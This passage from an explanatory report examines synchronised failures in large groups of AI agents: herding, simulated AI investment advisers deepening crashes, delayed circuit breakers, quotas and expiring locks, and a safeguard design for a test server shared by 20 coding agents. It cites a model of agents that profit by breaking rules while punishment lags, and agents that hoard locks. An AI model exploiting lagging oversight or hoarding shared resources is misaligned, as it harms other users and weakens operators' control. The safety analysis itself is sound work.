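| 10 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 10 |
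| 23 | 1.035 | Grows until something runs out |

The agents are the same in every row. Even a trial with half of them would give little hint of what happens with all 20. Measuring correlation also requires at least two agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and moving gradually to settings where a failure could do more harm. The table is a reason to increase the number of agents in small steps near the planned size and to estimate r at each step.

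### Hiding choices until everyone has judged

The direct remedy for herding is to hide agents' choices from one another, and this worked in the song experiment. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that AI reviewers of scientific work record their assessments before they see anyone else's. Reading agents' written reasoning may also be a simple way to check for herding. In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the songs' popularity in every log from the worlds with popularity counts.

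When agents can't see each other's choices, each has to do its own research instead of building on what others have found. Hiding which tasks agents have claimed would be a bad idea, since two of them might then do the same one. A sensible compromise is to show claimed tasks immediately and judgments only after a deadline.

Agents can still act alike if they all receive the same message. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on one model chose between roads that got slower as they filled. With only a tip, they stayed close to an even split and averaged 64 minutes. A shared warning made them avoid the less crowded road, and all-agent groups averaged about 96 minutes.

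### Changing the selling rules or the opinions

Kohli's simulation, published in October 2026, compares the largest number of safeguards. Its AI advisers manage portfolios of 20 large US companies' shares, and cash, for many clients. They follow formulas and don't run language models, but Kohli based the agreement between their views on measurements of real models. Returns come from blocks of actual share prices between 1990 and 2022. Each simulated day has four steps:

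1. Each adviser forms a view of every share. Part of the view is common to all AI providers, part is specific to one provider, and part is specific to the client.
2. If the client talks to the adviser that day, the adviser shifts money towards the shares it prefers. Clients talk to their advisers more after large market moves.
3. Automatic rules check the risk. Half the advisers cut their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve them when the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.
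4. The advisers trade at once, and their combined orders move prices. The effect grows with the square root of the orders that the market hasn't yet absorbed, so four times the selling has twice the effect.

Kohli measured the "tail loss", a five-day fall caused by the AI advisers so large that only 1% of five-day periods are worse. It was 1.4% when the advisers managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by advisers with the same views that reviewed each client only once a month.

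The table shows what happened when Kohli changed one part of the system at a time, and then three together. The last column is the change in clients' yearly return after adjusting for risk, in percentage points:

| Change | Tail loss | Clients' return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| More personal views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
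| Different risk settings for each adviser | −52% | −0.02 |
| Strict limit on total trading | −59% | +0.58 |
| Spread trades, different settings and a looser limit | −63% | +0.36 |

Changing the automatic risk rules reduced the tail loss, but changing the advisers' views did not. The rules make many advisers cut all their shareholdings at once, whereas views mostly move money from one share to another, which barely lowers the market as a whole. The combined safeguards had no measurable cost, but the estimates of clients' returns are too uncertain to show that clients were better off.

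The best remedy depended on which rule the advisers used. When every adviser had a volatility rule, different settings cut the tail loss by 65%, and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every adviser had the loss rule, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34%, while different settings made no clear difference.

Views can still do harm, although the model limits how much selling they can cause. Each client has a fixed long-term share of money in the market, and views only tilt the portfolio around it. When Kohli gave every adviser the same false pessimistic message, the market fell about 1.2%, regardless of how many providers there were. When the message reached only one provider, the market fell 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10%. Using several providers limits the damage from a fault in one of them, but it does nothing to reduce synchronised selling.

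Kohli also tested warning signs on 240 simulated economies with widely varying settings, using the first half of each to predict the tail loss in the second half. Concentration among providers did not predict the loss, and the correlation of views explained only 12% of its variation. An index that combined market volatility, the effect of trades on prices and how much the advisers' total trading varied explained 56%. Adding an estimate of r made no difference, probably because r was small in most of these economies. Overall volatility would have been a poor warning sign, because it rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% when advisers managed 15% of the market.

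This model represents other investors only through its price formula. Real investors might buy the shares cheaply and soften a crash, or sell ahead of the advisers and deepen it. Kohli also replayed real crises with advisers managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the advisers deepened the crash by 8.6 percentage points, and the combined safeguards reduced this to 2.5 points, with an equally large margin of error. In the slower decline of 2008, the advisers sold early, and the market's lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

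### Breakers that act too late

A circuit breaker can interrupt a chain reaction only if it triggers early enough. When Wang and Saxena replayed four hoaxes in their market of trading agents, the pauses that US exchanges use for single shares didn't trigger once in 1,500 runs. A faster safeguard and hard limits on the agents kept the deepest fall to 1.3% on average. A breaker can also trigger too easily. Kohli's strict trading limit was in force on 54% of days, whereas a looser limit, combined with spread trades and different settings, was needed on only 0.7%.

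A late response can also cause swings of its own. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled agents that gain by breaking a rule while an institution punishes them on the basis of old reports. Let x be a small departure from balance, k the strength of the correction and d the delay. Then

dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

At the border of stability, x keeps swinging by the same amount. Substituting x = cos(ωt) gives cos(ωd) = 0 and ω = k, so the first border is at kd = π/2, or about 1.57. If a safeguard corrects 10% of a departure per minute, its information can be up to 15.7 minutes old. If it corrects 20%, the limit is 7.9 minutes. In Huberman and Hogg's model, weak reactions were safe at any delay. In this model, even a weak correction causes swings if it is late enough, because nothing else pulls the system back.

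Itkin then simulated 240 simple agents on a network. When agents reacted immediately to lenient periods, runs were stable without a delay, but 96% had large swings once the delay reached eight steps. Agents that ignored the institution's signals never produced large swings. Agents that learned from past punishments produced them in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps, though many of their runs were unstable even with no delay. These results suggest reopening a system gradually after a stop, so that waiting agents can't all rush back in at once.

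A circuit breaker can also leave work half done. If it stops an agent that has changed a database's format but hasn't yet updated the programs that read the database, the pause may do more damage than the original problem. Refusing new work while letting current jobs finish is usually safer.

### Quotas, expiring locks and spare capacity

A quota limits how much one agent can take, and an expiring lock frees a resource that its holder fails to release. Expiry would have been useful at Cursor, where agents sometimes never released their locks, but Cursor dropped the locks and didn't test it. Quotas can leave capacity idle while a busy agent waits, and a lock that expires too soon can let two agents change the same file.

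Spare capacity weakens every chain reaction that starts with a shortage, but agents whose demand is correlated need much more of it. Suppose 20 agents each need a slot on a test server 20% of the time, so they need four slots on average. If they act independently, demand has a standard deviation of 1.8. If the correlation between each pair of agents is 0.3, the standard deviation is 4.6. Covering demand up to two standard deviations above average takes 8 slots for the independent agents and 14 for the correlated ones, so with correlated agents the operator would pay for ten slots that are idle on average.

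More capacity may only raise the number of agents needed for a crash. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a market five times as deep still crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. They calculate that 1,500 is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although a crash would require all 1,500 to trade one stock on one model's decisions. Splitting each agent's sales into smaller orders also raised the number needed, but 400 agents were still enough to cause a crash.

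### Different models watching the same crowd

Mixing models reduces errors that come from a shared model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that it may not help if the agents still respond to one another. In their theorem, the agents share no model, prompt or tool, and each has its own independent source of harm, with an average of m. Each agent also adds λ times the average harm of the others. The group's average harm L therefore satisfies

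L = m + λL, so L = m/(1 − λ)

The important assumption is that λ rises under stress, because agents then rely more on one another. If λ rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.8 under stress, the average harm with m = 1 rises from 1.25 to 5. Adding more agents, or more kinds of model, doesn't shrink this gap. If λ were always 0.5, the average harm would stay close to 2, which is higher than without interaction, but it wouldn't jump suddenly.

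Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it. They also give every agent the same λ, but the song experiment found that real models differ greatly in how much they follow others. Adding models that rarely follow could therefore lower the group's average response. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on model diversity alone, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless.

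One proposed remedy is to divide the agents into groups whose members interact only with each other. If each of four groups is under stress 5% of the time, independently of the others, all four are under stress together about six times in a million. This protection fails if one event, such as the loss of a shared server, hits every group. Separating the groups also prevents useful findings from spreading between them.

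Agents need to behave differently from one another, whatever models they run on. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, giving the agents five investor personas made them less alike but didn't prevent the crash. In the road experiment, mixing agents with people worked better, because people tended to take the road that the agents avoided. Average travel time was 61 minutes with five agents in the group and 71 with 15, compared with about 96 in all-agent groups. But with 15 agents, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so whoever the agents were travelling for got the longer trips.

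### Rewards that create diversity

Designers can let rewards set the mix of behaviours instead of choosing it themselves, as Hogg and Huberman (1991) do in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*. In Youssefmir and Huberman's description, agents occasionally reconsider their strategy and pick each one with a probability equal to its users' share of the total payoff. Suppose 60% of agents use strategy A and earn 5 each on average, while 40% use strategy B and earn 7.5. Each strategy then brings in half the total, so half of the agents that reconsider choose B, and the share of agents using B grows.

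*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* gives an example in which agents could choose among 100 strategies, which used information with delays from 5 to 45. The chaotic swings died out as the agents spread across the strategies. Agents with information of different ages react at different times, so their moves partly cancel out. The paper also calculates the minimum diversity needed for stability.

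This differs from adding noise to decisions, which made Kohli's advisers trade far more and earn less, and from giving language models private random numbers, which few of them used properly. But the mix can still drift under the rewards, so bursts of instability return. To guarantee a spread, a designer could give agents different fixed delays, but the system would then adapt less well when conditions changed.

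### A test server for 20 coding agents

Suppose that 20 coding agents share a server with eight slots. A test normally takes five minutes and never more than 12, and each agent needs one every 25 minutes. Average demand is four slots. If the agents act independently, demand exceeds eight only about 1% of the time. Four settings would deal with the main dangers:

| Setting | Value | Failure it addresses |
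|---|---|---|
| Quota | One slot per agent | A few agents filling the server |
| Lock expiry | 15 minutes | Hoarding by agents that crash or forget |
| Retry delay | Random, up to 15 minutes | A retry storm after an outage |
| Stop rule | No new tests for five minutes if the server breaks down in more than half of the last ten | A chain reaction that keeps the server overloaded |

Without a quota, two agents that each split a test into four parts could fill all eight slots. But under a quota, an agent with several tests has to run them one at a time, even when the server is nearly empty.

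**Lock expiry.** The agents start 48 tests an hour. If they fail to release the lock after 5% of them, they lose 2.4 slots an hour, and every slot on the server is blocked after about 3 hours and 20 minutes. With a 15-minute expiry, abandoned locks take up 0.6 slots on average. The server must also end any test whose lock has expired, or two tests could run in the same slot.

**Retry delay.** If all 20 agents need a test at once and the server is working, it can queue the requests, and the average wait is four minutes. A server that is down can't keep a queue, so if every agent retries after exactly one minute, all 20 requests keep arriving together. Random delays of up to 15 minutes spread the requests out to 1.3 a minute, below the 1.6 tests a minute that the server can complete, but they delay each request by 7.5 minutes on average. Ordinary code should choose the random delay, and an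 agent that is refused again should double its maximum delay.

The stop rule should count only breakdowns of the server, because a test that finds a bug is working as intended. During the stop, tests already running can finish. The server then reopens with two slots and increases to four after five minutes and to eight after another five. A false alarm delays the team a little, but no agent loses half-finished work.

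None of these settings would stop all 20 agents from copying the same wrong fix, and the server could look healthy while they did it. To guard against that, the team needs reviewers that record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and preferably a check that doesn't rely on a language model.

Before relying on the design, the operator could switch off four slots for ten minutes and record the extra requests and the recovery time. Repeating the trial with one safeguard turned off at a time would show which ones matter. For instance, if the server recovers just as fast without random retry delays, retries weren't keeping it overloaded.
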